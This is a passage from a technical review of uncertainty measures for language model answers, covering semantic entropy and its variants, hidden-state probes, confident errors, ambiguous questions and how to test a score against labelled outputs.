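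Like sequence entropy, semantic entropy describes the question and the model. All ten answers share the value of 0.90, so it can't be used to choose among them. One way to choose is to compare the group shares and pick an answer from the largest group, which amounts to a majority vote by meaning. This makes voting possible for free-text answers, which can mean the same thing without being identical strings.

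Ten samples also make the counting version rather coarse. Ten answers allow only 42 combinations of group sizes, and the smallest entropy above zero is 0.33 nats, for a split of nine to one. Many questions therefore get the same score.

### How well it detects wrong answers

Kuhn and colleagues tested semantic entropy on OPT, a family of base models from 2022, using about 8,000 questions each from TriviaQA and CoQA, with ten answers per question. For the largest model they tested, with 30 billion parameters, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA. Both scores were higher than those for the entropy of the exact texts, with or without division by length.

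Counting the meanings came fairly close on TriviaQA, with an AUROC of 0.79, but reached only 0.66 on CoQA. On TriviaQA, the model gave an average of 1.9 different meanings when its answer was right and 3.9 when it was wrong. The CoQA averages were closer together, at 1.3 and 1.8, so the count was less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones.

The sampling temperature affected the results of these tests. At low temperatures, the answers were too similar to reveal much uncertainty, while at high temperatures, more of the answers were wrong. A temperature of 0.5 gave the best AUROC on TriviaQA. Farquhar and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1 but excluded improbable tokens, and they did not find the method particularly sensitive to such details.

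The evaluation covered six chat models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, which answered five sets of questions in full sentences. The questions covered trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, search queries and arithmetic. Over the 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, and its results for the three model families were all between 0.78 and 0.81. The average was 0.691 for the entropy of the exact texts, 0.687 for a classifier trained on the models' internal activations, and 0.698 for asking the model whether its own answer was true, with examples in the prompt.

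The 0.691 comes from a baseline that averages surprisal per token over the same ten samples, not from path entropy. The comparison therefore shows the benefit of grouping by meaning but not the benefit of sampling. Direct comparisons with token entropy from a single answer have been much closer. Gabriel and Wang, for instance, found that the entropy of the first meaningful token slightly outperformed agreement in meaning over ten samples.

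Farquhar and colleagues say that semantic entropy detects confabulations, their term for wrong answers that change arbitrarily between runs. For example, when asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, one model sometimes named the right mutation of the KRAS protein and sometimes a similar wrong one. The reported AUROC of 0.790 also counts errors that the model repeats consistently, which they don't expect semantic entropy to find, so they regard it as a lower bound on its AUROC for confabulations alone.

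Grouping answers by meaning can also cause errors. In one reported example, some answers gave a television service's launch date as 1998 and others as 1 October 1998. The full date entails the year, but the year doesn't entail the full date, so the method put the answers in separate groups and flagged a correct answer as a confabulation.

Longer texts need an extra step, because two biographies of the same person may agree on every fact they share and still differ in what they mention. Farquhar and colleagues split each biography into claims and had a language model write questions that each claim would answer. They then sampled three new answers to each question and measured semantic entropy over these answers and the original claim. On 150 claims about 21 people, this method did better than asking the model whether each claim was true. The sample is small, and a more elaborate form of self-assessment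 did slightly better than semantic entropy once more than 20% of the claims had been discarded.

### The cost in samples and comparisons

Generating the answers takes most of the computation. Ten samples require about ten times as much generation as one answer, or about eleven times if the answer being evaluated is generated separately, as it usually is.

Comparing every pair among n answers takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, or 45 for ten answers, and each comparison may need a check in both directions. In practice, the software compares a new answer with only one member of each existing group. This takes 12 comparisons in the example above if the six Paris answers come first, followed by Lyon and then Marseille, and nine if all ten answers agree.

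These comparisons take little compute with a small entailment model. They take more in the version by Farquhar and colleagues, who used GPT-3.5 to judge entailment because its judgements agreed well with those of human raters.

### Meanings that the sample missed

A small sample tends to underestimate semantic entropy because it misses rare meanings. Suppose a model answers Paris 95% of the time and Lyon 5% of the time. The true semantic entropy is 0.20 nats, but there is a 60% chance that all ten samples will be Paris, which gives an estimate of zero.

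McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, borrow a correction from ecology, where researchers estimate how many species a survey has missed. If many meanings turn up only once, there are probably others that haven't turned up at all. The Good–Turing estimate is

number of meanings ≈ k × n / (n − f)

where k is the number of groups found, n the number of answers and f the number of groups with a single answer. In the example with ten answers, this gives 3 × 10 / 9, or 3.33 meanings. Adjusting the entropy to match raises it from 0.90 to 1.06 nats.

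The formula divides by zero if every answer has a different meaning, so McCabe and colleagues combine it with a second estimate, based on how strongly the answers entail one another. They tested the combined estimate on five models of 4 to 12 billion parameters and four sets of questions, using semantic entropy from 100 samples as the reference. With ten samples, the combined estimate had a lower squared error than the counting version in all 20 cases. For Gemma-3-12B on biomedical questions, the error fell from 1.79 to 0.69.

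The correction also improved the detection of wrong answers, but the estimated number of meanings did even better, ranking among the best methods tested and above semantic entropy computed with token probabilities. This fits Kuhn and colleagues' finding that a simple count of meanings is already a reasonable score.

Good–Turing doesn't help when all the answers agree, because no group contains just one answer and the formula estimates that there is only one meaning. The entailment-based estimate can still be slightly above one if the answers don't entail one another perfectly, which might reflect real doubt or only a difference in wording.

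### Getting by with fewer samples

Using sequence probabilities can reduce the number of samples needed. If a single sampled text has a probability of 0.9, all other meanings together have at most 0.1, even if few answers have been sampled. Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, build this limit into a Bayesian estimate. They start with a range of possible distributions over meanings, update it with how often each meaning was sampled, and rule out any distribution that gives a meaning less probability than its sampled texts have in total. The estimate is the average entropy of the remaining distributions.

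The method also needs a prior for the number of possible meanings, which is unknown. Ciosek and colleagues took theirs from 200 other prompts for each model and dataset. This requires sampling answers to those prompts, but not knowing the correct ones.

The tests covered three models with 3 to 24 billion parameters and four sets of questions. With two samples per question, the average AUROC over the 12 combinations of model and question set was 0.749, compared with 0.677 for the counting version. With five samples, the averages were closer, at 0.781 and 0.765.

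The method can also keep sampling answers to a question until the remaining uncertainty about the entropy is small enough, so questions that are hard to assess get more answers. With this rule, it needed on average 59% as many samples as earlier estimators to reach the same AUROC.

Ciosek and colleagues report that the method is often competitive even with a single sample, which they call counterintuitive. But with one sample, the estimate depends only on that answer's probability, the same information sequence surprisal uses. Xu and colleagues also found plain surprisal to be a strong baseline. Unlike the counting version, the method won't work if a service returns only text.

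### Reading semantic entropy from hidden states

In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict semantic entropy from a model's hidden states, the vectors it computes internally at each token. For each training question, they saved the hidden state from one greedy answer, then sampled ten more answers and computed their discrete semantic entropy. They split the entropy values into high and low and fitted a logistic regression to predict which group a question belongs to.

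Training the probe requires repeated sampling but no reference answers. Once trained, it needs only one generation. It can also use the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything, with only slightly worse results. Across models and datasets, probes in the later layers distinguished high from low semantic entropy with an AUROC of 0.7 to 0.95.

Kossen and colleagues suspect that some of the highest values arose partly because the probe learned to recognise yes–no questions, which are common in one dataset and allow few different meanings. They obtained more convincing evidence by adding to each TriviaQA question a passage containing its answer. This raised the accuracy of Llama-2-7B from 26% to 78% and lowered its average semantic entropy from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions also fell, although it had not been trained on prompts with such passages.

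Kossen and colleagues tested how well these probes detect wrong answers, compared with probes trained directly on whether answers were right. The two kinds did about equally well on datasets used in training. On datasets left out of training, the semantic entropy probes had a higher AUROC in all six comparisons, by 2 to 11 percentage points. This may be because hidden states seem to represent uncertainty more consistently across datasets than they represent correctness.

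The probes still performed worse than semantic entropy computed from ten samples. They also require access to the model's internals. Because they are trained to predict semantic entropy, there is no reason to expect them to detect errors that the model repeats across samples.

### Comparing the answers may be the weak part

A semantic uncertainty measure needs a way to compare two answers and a way to combine the comparisons into one number. Most research has focused on combining them. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (Hoche, Guimard and Franchi, 2026) argues that the comparisons matter more, because they usually come from models built for other purposes.

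They tested several such models on sets of 1,000 pairs of answers. Entailment models often failed to match a short correct answer with a long one. For example, "It is Paris" means the same as a full sentence naming Paris as the French capital, but such pairs had an average similarity of only 0.29. A general-purpose sentence encoder, which turns each text into a vector, had the opposite problem, giving an average similarity of 0.91 to pairs in which one answer copied the other but changed the key fact.

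Hoche and colleagues trained their own encoder, which reads the question together with the answer. They sampled answers from Llama-3.1-8B, and another model marked each one as right or wrong against a reference. Training moved the embeddings of right answers to the same question closer together and moved those of right and wrong answers further apart. The wrong answers often used nearly the same words as the right ones, so the encoder had to distinguish them by the fact being asked about.

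The tests covered six other models, three of which answer questions about images, with three datasets each and 20 answers per question. The table shows the average AUROC with the original comparisons and with the new encoder.

| Method | Original | New encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.610 | 0.726 |
| Kernel Language Entropy | 0.682 | 0.756 |
| Entropy of the similarity matrix | 0.679 | 0.759 |
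| Mean token entropy (one answer) | 0.640 | 0.678 |

Kernel Language Entropy uses graded similarities between answers instead of the separate groups used in semantic entropy. It was the strongest existing method, scoring 0.68, while the best result with the new encoder was 0.76. Across seven variants of the sampling methods, the encoder improved 120 of 126 results. It also cut the time for comparing 20 answers from more than a second to about 0.03 seconds, because it processes each answer once instead of processing every pair.

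With the original comparisons, mean token entropy from one answer beat semantic entropy from 20 answers. In the last row of the table, the encoder instead gives more weight to the tokens that matter most for the answer. This weighting helped on average but lowered the AUROC on HotpotQA from 0.738 to 0.699.

The size of the improvement is partly due to weak baselines. Semantic entropy with entailment had an average AUROC of 0.577 on TriviaQA, where Kuhn and colleagues reported 0.83 and Ciosek and colleagues found 0.69 to 0.78 with just five samples. The models and answer formats differ, but the entailment model seems to have worked unusually badly here. Using a stronger language model to judge entailment, as Farquhar and colleagues did, would make the comparison a harder test.

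Hoche and colleagues report that the encoder groups identical wrong answers together. If it works as intended, better comparisons will make repeated errors look more certain. The training data could weaken this effect, which would be another advantage of the encoder. It learned to bring right answers together but never saw two matching wrong answers as a pair, so it might rate agreement on a wrong answer lower than agreement on a right one.

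### When every answer agrees

If all the samples mean the same thing, semantic entropy is zero whether the answer is right or wrong. It therefore cannot detect what Tan and colleagues call self-consistent errors, a limitation that Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. How much this limitation matters depends on how often all of a model's samples share one meaning.

Post-training may make this more common. *The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) studied the effect of preference tuning, which trains a model to favour the answers that people or other models prefer. In the main test, Qwen3-14B answered each of 790 TruthfulQA questions ten times at a temperature of 1. The share of questions for which all ten answers fell into one group depended heavily on how Liu compared the answers.

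| How answers were grouped | Questions | Share with one group |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity between text vectors | 790 | 79.0% |
| Overlap in pairs of characters | 790 | 40.0% |
| Overlap in pairs of characters | 200 | 28.5% |
| Mutual entailment (three models) | 200 | 6.0–9.0% |

Liu uses character overlap as the main measure and describes it as the most conservative one, but entailment gave much lower figures on the same 200 questions. Character overlap can also merge contradictory answers. "The capital is Paris" and "The capital is Lyon" share 14 of their 22 distinct character pairs, an overlap of 0.64, which is above the merging threshold of 0.4. Entailment probably makes the opposite error, separating paraphrases, as Hoche and colleagues found, so the true share is uncertain.

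The paper reports that the share of questions whose answers all fall into one group rises from 28% to 55% as the overlap required for merging rises from 0.3 to 0.5. A stricter requirement cannot increase that share, so either the description of the rule or the figures must be wrong.

Answer length also matters. The main tests seem to have limited answers to 40 tokens. On 50 questions, raising the limit to 200 tokens reduced the share of questions whose answers all fell into one group from 32% to 8%, though the paper's abstract gives 33.5% for 200 questions, also at 200 tokens. Some of the reduction is mechanical, since long texts have more room to differ in wording.

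### How far preference tuning is responsible

All of the answers from the base version of Qwen3-14B fell into a single group on 1.0% of the 200 questions, compared with 28.5% for the tuned version. The rate was much lower for other tuned models: 0.5% for Tulu 3, 1.0% for Mistral-7B, 4.0% for Zephyr and 5.5% for Llama-3.2-3B, all measured by character overlap. Anyone planning to use semantic entropy should therefore check how often this happens with their own model, which requires no labels.

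Liu attributes the collapse to preference tuning rather than to the supervised training on example responses that usually comes before it, based on a comparison of three stages of Zephyr on 200 questions. The share of questions whose answers all fell into one group was 0.0% for the base model, 1.5% (three questions) after supervised training and 4.0% (eight questions) after preference tuning.

The average number of groups, however, fell from 9.3 to 8.6 with supervised training and to 8.0 with preference tuning, which suggests that the two stages contributed about equally. In Tulu 3, the number of groups rose slightly during the final stage, which also included reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. Qwen3-14B, which showed by far the largest effect, has no published version from between the two stages, so its reduction in variety can be attributed to post-training as a whole but not to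 a particular part of it.

### Does token entropy still help?

Semantic entropy gives the same score to every question whose answers all form one group, so its AUROC on those questions is exactly 0.50. On these questions, which made up 40% of the total, mean token entropy from a single greedy answer had an AUROC of 0.60. Over all 790 questions, it also had an AUROC of 0.60, compared with about 0.55 and 0.54 for semantic entropy with the first two grouping methods in the table.

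Token entropy therefore contains a little information that the samples don't. Tan and colleagues likewise found that scores based on token probabilities did little better than chance on errors the model repeats. The 0.60 also depends on how the answers are marked. It comes from a marking model with only 3 billion parameters, and marking by word overlap gave 0.57.

Token entropy did better on 500 grade-school arithmetic problems, with an AUROC of up to 0.72. But response length alone reached 0.85, and adding entropy did not improve on that.

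These results come from a single-author study of models with at most 14 billion parameters. The advantage it reports for token entropy is plausible, but it goes too far in claiming that all scores based on token probabilities must rank answers in the same order when the samples agree. Entropy and surprisal can still rank them differently. In the Bank of Canada example, *raise* with four hundred improbable alternatives has a lower surprisal than *cut* in the original distribution (0.51 against 1.20 nats) but a higher entropy (3.07 against 0.90). The choice of score therefore still matters on questions where all the sampled answers fall into one group.

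### Semantic Energy

In *Semantic Energy*, Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025) address the same failure by using logits instead of probabilities. The softmax discards the overall level of the logits, since adding 5 to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. They argue that this level carries information about how familiar the model is with a subject.

The method samples and groups answers as before. It then computes an energy for each group:

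energy = −(1/n) × the sum of the answers' mean logits

where n is the total number of sampled answers, the sum covers only the answers in the group, and each mean is over the tokens the model chose. Lower energy indicates a more reliable answer. If the mean logit is 20 for all ten answers about France, the energy is −12 for Paris, −6 for Lyon and −2 for Marseille. The score therefore depends on both agreement and logits, and unlike semantic entropy it can rank answers to the same question.

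Ma and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B and ERNIE-21B-A3B on one English and one Chinese set of factual questions. Semantic Energy had a higher AUROC than semantic entropy in all four combinations of model and dataset, by 2.8 to 5.9 percentage points. Where all the answers had the same meaning, its AUROC was 0.59 to 0.67, compared with 0.50 for semantic entropy. Their figures imply that between 14% and 44% of these unanimous answers were wrong.

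The improvement may not come from the logits. The main comparison includes only semantic entropy, which gives the same score to every question whose answers are unanimous, so any informative score would beat it there. Mean token entropy and surprisal would have been better baselines for those questions. Liu found a similar AUROC with token entropy, although the models and questions were different.

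The level of the logits also has no fixed meaning. Subtracting 20 from every logit in the example would leave the model's behaviour unchanged but bring all three energies to zero. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the training loss doesn't make logits behave like energies, and that any such behaviour comes indirectly from how developers initialise and regularise the model. We therefore can't expect a threshold that works for one model to work for another.

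Computing Semantic Energy requires the raw logits, which can't be recovered from the token probabilities that some commercial services return. With those services, token entropy or surprisal is the more practical fallback when all the samples agree, as in the system by Pawar and colleagues. Either can be computed from an answer the model has already generated.

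## Confident errors and harmless uncertainty

Uncertainty scores are misleading when a model assigns high probability to a wrong answer or spreads probability across several right ones. A user who relies on the score may accept the wrong answer in the first case and discard a right one in the second. A better way of combining token entropies can't solve either problem, because in both cases the entropy correctly measures how the model distributes probability.

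### Wrong answers to questions the model can answer

A model may be sure of a wrong answer because it learned something false. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak et al., 2025) sets such cases aside and looks for confident errors on questions the model can answer correctly. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman et al., 2025) extends this work with more prompts and a check on whether the model has the knowledge.

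In the later paper, each model answered every question six times, once with greedy decoding and five times at a temperature of 0.5. A question counted as known if all six answers matched the reference and as unknown if none did. For three base models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, about two thirds of the questions in TriviaQA counted as known, as did about a third of those in Natural Questions, another set of factual questions. Fewer than 6% of questions had some answers that matched and some that didn't.

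The researchers then asked the known questions again with different prompts. Some prompts asked for accurate answers, some imitated a hesitant user, and one described two students who only needed to pass a test. The models got 4% to 14% of the known questions wrong. For example, Gemma-2-9B first called a solid with five flat faces a pentahedron, but called it a pentagon when the prompt asked for "information that is fully correct and factual". The new prompts contained one worked example instead of three, so the change in wording may not explain all of these errors.

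To check the knowledge test, Simhi and colleagues tried to correct the errors by steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's activations. The vector points from the average for wrong answers towards the average for right ones. Steering should help mainly when the model already has the answer. On TriviaQA, it corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known questions and 5% to 7% of those on unknown questions. This supports the classification, although most errors on known questions remained.

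### How many of these errors are confident

Both papers measured certainty by the probability of the first answer token, by its lead over the second most probable token, and by semantic entropy. They set each measure's threshold to minimise the number of wrong answers above it plus the number of right answers below it. They used equal numbers of right and wrong answers, which gave a stricter threshold than the natural mix.

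In *HACK*, 9% to 43% of the errors on known questions counted as confident, depending on the model, dataset and measure. The earlier paper found 10% to 40%. Measured by first-token probability, the base version of Mistral-7B made confident errors on roughly 1% of all known questions in TriviaQA and 4% in Natural Questions.

First-token probability can overstate certainty. If *pentagon* and *pentahedron* both begin with the token *pent*, that token may have a probability close to 1 even when the rest of the word is uncertain. An entropy trace would show a peak at the next token. Semantic entropy avoids this problem. When certainty was measured this way instead, the share of Mistral's errors classed as confident fell from 18% to 11% on TriviaQA and from 40% to 20% on Natural Questions.

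Any imperfect measure leaves some errors above the threshold, so these percentages alone don't show that confident errors are a special kind of error. Stronger evidence is that the same confident errors recurred with different prompts. On Natural Questions, with confidence measured by first-token probability, two sets of confident errors from different prompts overlapped by 26% to 41%, compared with 5% to 14% for random sets of errors of the same size. But if a model's certainty depends more on the question than on the prompt, some of the extra overlap would occur even if confident errors weren't a special kind.

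Instruction tuning made Mistral more confident in its errors. About 20% of the base model's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5. After tuning, about 20% had a first-token probability of at least 0.9. Gemma-2-27B was at least as confident in its errors as the smaller 9-billion-parameter version.

### Why the model's own probabilities can't reveal them

Suppose that before each of two Bank of Canada meetings, a model gives *raise* a probability of 0.99 and *hold* 0.01. The bank raises rates at one meeting and holds them at the other. Token entropy is 0.056 nats for both meetings, and surprisal and semantic entropy are also the same because they come from the same probabilities. Sampling more answers would only give a more accurate estimate of the 0.99.

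Any formula that uses only the model's output probabilities can rank answers by how sure the model is, which is useful if surer answers are right more often. But it can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones when their output distributions are the same.

This is also why confidence weighting can make a vote less accurate, and why semantic entropy fails when all the samples agree. Such agreement may be more common after preference tuning. Scores that use the text itself, the model's hidden states or outside evidence don't have this limit.

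Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, describes the missing information as disagreement with a stronger model. If p is the model's probability for a token and q is the stronger model's, the disagreement is

δ = log p − log q

and, averaging over the tokens the model might produce,

mean of δ² = (mean of δ)² + variance of δ

The mean of δ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models. Chakrabarti calls this mean "bias" and the variance of δ "risk". If the stronger model assigns probability 0.05 to *raise* and 0.95 to *hold*, the bias is 2.91 nats and the variance is 0.56. If the two models agree exactly, both are zero. The weaker model's entropy is 0.056 nats in both cases.

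Chakrabarti goes too far in arguing that no component of the risk term can be computed from the model's own output, because part of the variance comes from log p, which the model provides. When a model gives one token a probability of 1, the variance is zero, so its disagreement with the stronger model is all bias. In the example, bias makes up 94% of the total. Still, calculating either term requires q, which is enough to support the argument about confident errors.

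### Errors that build on earlier errors

Once a model has written a false claim, that claim becomes part of its input, and text that agrees with it becomes easier to predict. Chakrabarti tested whether this makes later errors look more certain. Four Qwen3 models wrote long factual answers, and another model checked each claim by searching the web. The table compares the average semantic entropy of the first unsupported claim in a run with that of the unsupported claims directly after it.

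| Model | First claim (nats) | Later claims (nats) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.365 | 0.264 | 28% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.296 | 0.204 | 31% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.306 | 0.203 | 34% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.255 | 0.167 | 34% |

There were almost four times as many later claims as first ones (10,900 against 2,858). Token entropy rose at the first unsupported claim and lost half of that rise within one token, while disagreement with a stronger model took three to five tokens to halve.

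The table covers only wrong claims. A detector needs semantic entropy to differ between wrong and right claims, and entropy may also be lower for right claims later in an answer. The result therefore suggests that later errors are harder to detect, but it doesn't show how much harder.

An unsupported claim was also more likely to follow another unsupported claim than to follow a supported one. The ratio rose from 1.08 for the smallest model to 1.71 for the 8-billion-parameter one. A low-entropy claim in a long answer therefore deserves less trust if it depends on an earlier high-entropy claim.

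Larger models made far fewer errors, although the paper's title suggests that they are less reliable. On one set of questions, the estimated share of unsupported claims rose from 63% at the start of an answer to about 72% at the end for the smallest Qwen3 model. For the 32-billion-parameter model, it rose faster, from 11% to about 28%, but was still much lower at the end.

### Questions with several right answers

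*Why Don't You Know?* examines how the type of question affects uncertainty scores. It uses 539 questions in three versions, which GPT-5 drafted and people checked. One version has a single right answer. Another accepts any of several answers, as in "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." The third leaves out so much context that no interpretation is more likely than the others.

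If a model knows N equally good answers and divides its probability evenly among them, each has a probability of 1/N and a surprisal of log N. A model that can name ten desert animals may therefore have a surprisal of 2.30 nats for each one, although none would be wrong. Grouping answers by meaning doesn't help, because *camel* and *scorpion* mean different things. Adding up the probabilities of all valid answers would solve the problem, but that requires knowing which answers are valid.

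The paper's main measure is the prediction rejection ratio, which shows how much better the remaining answers are after a system withholds its most uncertain ones. Withholding answers at random scores 0, and withholding the wrong ones first scores 1. The table gives averages over five models. Semantic Density combines token probabilities with the similarity between sampled answers.

| Measure | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, plus ambiguous questions | All three |
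|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean token entropy | 0.593 | 0.405 | 0.445 | 0.401 |
| Sequence surprisal | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 | 0.415 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| Semantic Density | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 | 0.379 |
| Confidence stated by the model | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |

The measures that performed best on questions with one right answer declined the most on questions with several. Mean token entropy stayed within about 0.02 of semantic entropy throughout, although it needs only one generated answer. The declines are averages, and for two of the five models some measures did slightly better on questions with several right answers.

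### Ambiguous questions

Ambiguous questions have the opposite effect, making uncertainty scores too low. The models almost never asked for clarification. They chose one interpretation and answered consistently, so their answers looked more certain than wrong answers to clear questions. Some of the loss in the table comes from the marking, which counted any direct answer to an ambiguous question as wrong, even if it matched the original answer.

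Changing the threshold can't fix both problems, because a more lenient threshold would keep more correct answers to open-ended questions but also accept more answers to ambiguous ones.

Token entropy is also poor at detecting vague medical questions. *Mind the Ambiguity* (Liu, Li et al., 2026) used a language model to rewrite clear medical questions as vague ones, mostly by removing clinical details or using broader terms. It then measured AUROC, the probability that a vague question scores higher than a clear one. Across four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and three sets of questions, AUROC averaged 0.52 for mean token entropy and 0.55 for semantic entropy, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. For Llama-3.1-8B on one set, the AUROC for token entropy was only 0.32, so the vague questions usually had lower entropy than the clear ones.

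### Wrong attempts with and without tools

A model's entropy can also be low when it answers a reasoning problem incorrectly, with or without tools. *AlphaDiana* reports long, incorrect attempts that had low mean entropy, both in the agent harness OpenCode and without a harness.

A model's entropy often fell after it received output from a tool, whether its final answer was right or wrong. The output gives the model something to restate or build on, which makes the next tokens easier to predict. This happens even if the output is irrelevant or comes from a mistaken calculation, so a fall in entropy after a tool call is weak evidence that the tool helped.

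Harnesses also affect how long a failing attempt continues. When Qwen3.5-27B answered GPQA-Diamond questions without a harness, its wrong attempts used 2.2 times as many tokens as its right ones. The ratio was 1.1 with the harness ZeroClaw, 3.3 with OpenCode and 11.9 with OpenClaw. Another model labelled 67% of 2,857 wrong attempts, from several models and tasks, as repeating themselves without progress. Repeated text is easy to predict, so a harness that lets a failing attempt keep repeating itself probably lowers the attempt's mean entropy.

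This effect of repetition is plausible but untested. The entropies also come from only the most probable tokens at each step, with their probabilities rescaled to sum to one, so some peaks may not appear.

### Adding the geometry of hidden states

Hidden states may contain information about errors that is missing from the output probabilities. In *Integrating Local and Global Entropy for Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs*, Medina, Isufaj and colleagues (2026) combine token entropy with a measure of how widely the hidden states spread during an answer. They expect the states to stay close to a few directions when the model recalls a fact and to spread out when it makes something up.

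For an answer of T tokens, let K be the T × T table of dot products between the hidden states in one layer. The spread is

S = −log (sum of squared entries of K / (sum of diagonal entries of K)²)

If two hidden states of length 1 point the same way, all four entries of K are 1 and the spread is −log(4/4), or zero. If they are at right angles, only the two diagonal entries are 1, so the spread is −log(2/4), or 0.69. Its highest possible value is log T. Medina and colleagues divide by log T, to make answers of different lengths comparable, and average over all layers to get a number G between 0 and 1. With the sign chosen so that higher values mean less certainty, their score is

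GLU = (1 + G) × L

where L is an average over the most uncertain tokens. For each of these tokens, they multiply the token entropy by a factor that is larger when the logits are low.

In tests on three models with 7 to 12 billion parameters and six sets of tasks, the score had an average AUROC of 0.676, compared with 0.655 for surprisal per token. It did well on TriviaQA (0.82 to 0.83) but was much weaker on TruthfulQA (0.55 to 0.64) and on long texts (0.36 to 0.65).

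Medina and colleagues say that hidden-state geometry recovers the confident errors that token-level scores miss, but their formula limits this recovery. Because G is at most 1, it can at most double L. An answer with an L of 0.05 can't score above 0.10, however widely its hidden states spread, so it will always look more reliable than an answer with an L of 0.20. If L is zero, the score is zero. Adding the two parts instead of multiplying them would avoid this, but it reduced the average AUROC to 0.621.

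It is also unclear how much the hidden states contribute. None of the 14 methods in the main comparison uses L alone, so the gain of 0.021 over surprisal may partly come from concentrating on the most uncertain tokens. The method needs no labels and only one generation, but it needs the hidden states from every layer, so it can't be used with most commercial services.

Probes trained on labelled answers may be more effective. Simhi and colleagues compared several ways of making a model abstain from wrong answers. Certainty-based methods did well overall but poorly on confident errors, which is unavoidable when errors are selected for their certainty. A linear probe on the hidden states did almost as well on confident errors as on others. Raising the share of confident errors in its training data to 65% improved the results further, and the probe then beat existing methods by 1% to 5%. Such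 a probe needs labelled errors from the model it will monitor, because different models make different errors.

### Asking for clarification

If a question is vague, the system can ask the user for more information. Liu and colleagues trained a linear probe to recognise vague medical questions from the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model writes anything. In one example, a question about treating an itchy rash scored 0.82, above the threshold of 0.5, so the system asked for details. After the user mentioned a new scented lotion and reported no fever or swelling, the score fell to 0.39 and the model answered.

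The probe had an average AUROC of 0.98 for separating vague from clear questions. This took 960 labelled training questions, though the probe still beat the other methods with 64. A language model wrote all the vague versions, so the probe may partly have learned to recognise that model's style or the lack of detail in its rewrites. The third test set was held out of training but has the same weakness. Vague questions from real patients would be a better test.

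Clarification raised accuracy by 4.8 to 17.5 percentage points, with an average of 9.5. The researchers simulated it by replacing each flagged question with its clear original, so users would have to supply exactly the missing details to get the same gain. Every question in the test was vague, so always asking for clarification would have worked at least about as well. For the same reason, the test doesn't show how often the probe would lead to unnecessary requests.

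The probe adds little computing time. Answering took 1.05 to 1.22 seconds per question with the probe and 10 to 26 seconds with semantic entropy. The larger drawback is an extra exchange with the user. The probe also can't detect a clearly worded question that contains a false medical fact.

### Checking against outside evidence

Clarification doesn't help if the question is clear and the model gives a wrong answer with high confidence. Catching such an error requires information from elsewhere, such as another model, a web search or a test of the answer.

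Another model can help if it makes different errors. In *HACK*, pairs of models were tested on questions that both had the knowledge to answer, and they mostly got different questions wrong, with an overlap of 9% to 16%. The overlap may be larger for false claims that are common in training data, since both models may have learned them.

Chakrabarti ran a stronger model alongside the one generating the answer. At steps where their predictions differed strongly, he reduced the probability of tokens with unusual values of δ while keeping the mean of δ fixed. Across six models from three families, this removed 35% to 74% of the unsupported claims in the rest of the answer, using the best setting for each model.

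Chakrabarti describes the result as an upper bound. Choosing the best setting for each model makes the result somewhat optimistic, and some of the improvement may come from the stronger model's knowledge, since its probabilities determine which tokens the software avoids. The stronger model also has to process every token, and anyone who can run that model could have it write the answer instead.

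A web search can catch errors that both models share, but it takes time for each claim and works only if reliable sources cover the subject. Checking only the high-entropy answers would save time but miss confident errors. Also checking a random sample of the low-entropy answers would show how common those errors are.

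## Testing a score and choosing among measures

No uncertainty measure works best on every task. One that detects wrong trivia answers well may do no better than chance on long summaries, or may even rate right answers as less reliable than wrong ones. Published comparisons can suggest which measures to try, but finding out whether one works for a particular model and task takes a separate test.

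### A test in six steps

1. Decide what the score is for. To withhold unreliable answers, it has to compare answers to different prompts. To choose among candidates, it has to compare answers to the same prompt. To flag false claims, it has to compare parts of one text.
2. Collect outputs from the system that will use the score, and compute every score on the same outputs.
3. Decide how to judge whether an output is right, and have people check a sample of the judgements.
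4. Add simple baselines: the number of tokens, sequence surprisal and, if there are several candidates, a majority vote.
5. Choose a metric that fits the purpose before looking at any results.
6. Use one set of labelled prompts to settle the score's direction and threshold, and another to measure how well it works.

A test can also use existing responses, if the model that wrote them is available to recompute the token distributions. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) did this with RAGTruth, a collection of responses in which people marked the claims that the source text doesn't support. Vashurin and colleagues warn that scoring one model's text with another model's probabilities biases the test.

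Scores other than path entropy also need their direction checked. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) tested six detection methods on 600 answers from four small models. Three of the methods, including semantic entropy, rated right answers as riskier than wrong ones. The test is small, and the error rate varied 37-fold across subject areas, so the reversal may partly reflect which area a question came from.

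Testing a score for choosing among candidate answers requires several answers to each prompt and a separate result for pairs from the same prompt, because those pairs barely affect a pooled AUROC. A useful direct check is whether the best-scored candidate is right more often than a random one or the winner of a majority vote.

Small test sets can't distinguish between scores that perform similarly. An AUROC of 0.70 has a standard error of about 0.04 with 100 right and 100 wrong answers, and about 0.01 with 1,000 of each. Agnimo and colleagues compare two scores by resampling the test set 1,000 times and recalculating the difference, which is more precise than comparing two separate error margins. If each prompt has several answers, they should be resampled together, since answers to the same prompt aren't independent.

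### Accuracy and coverage

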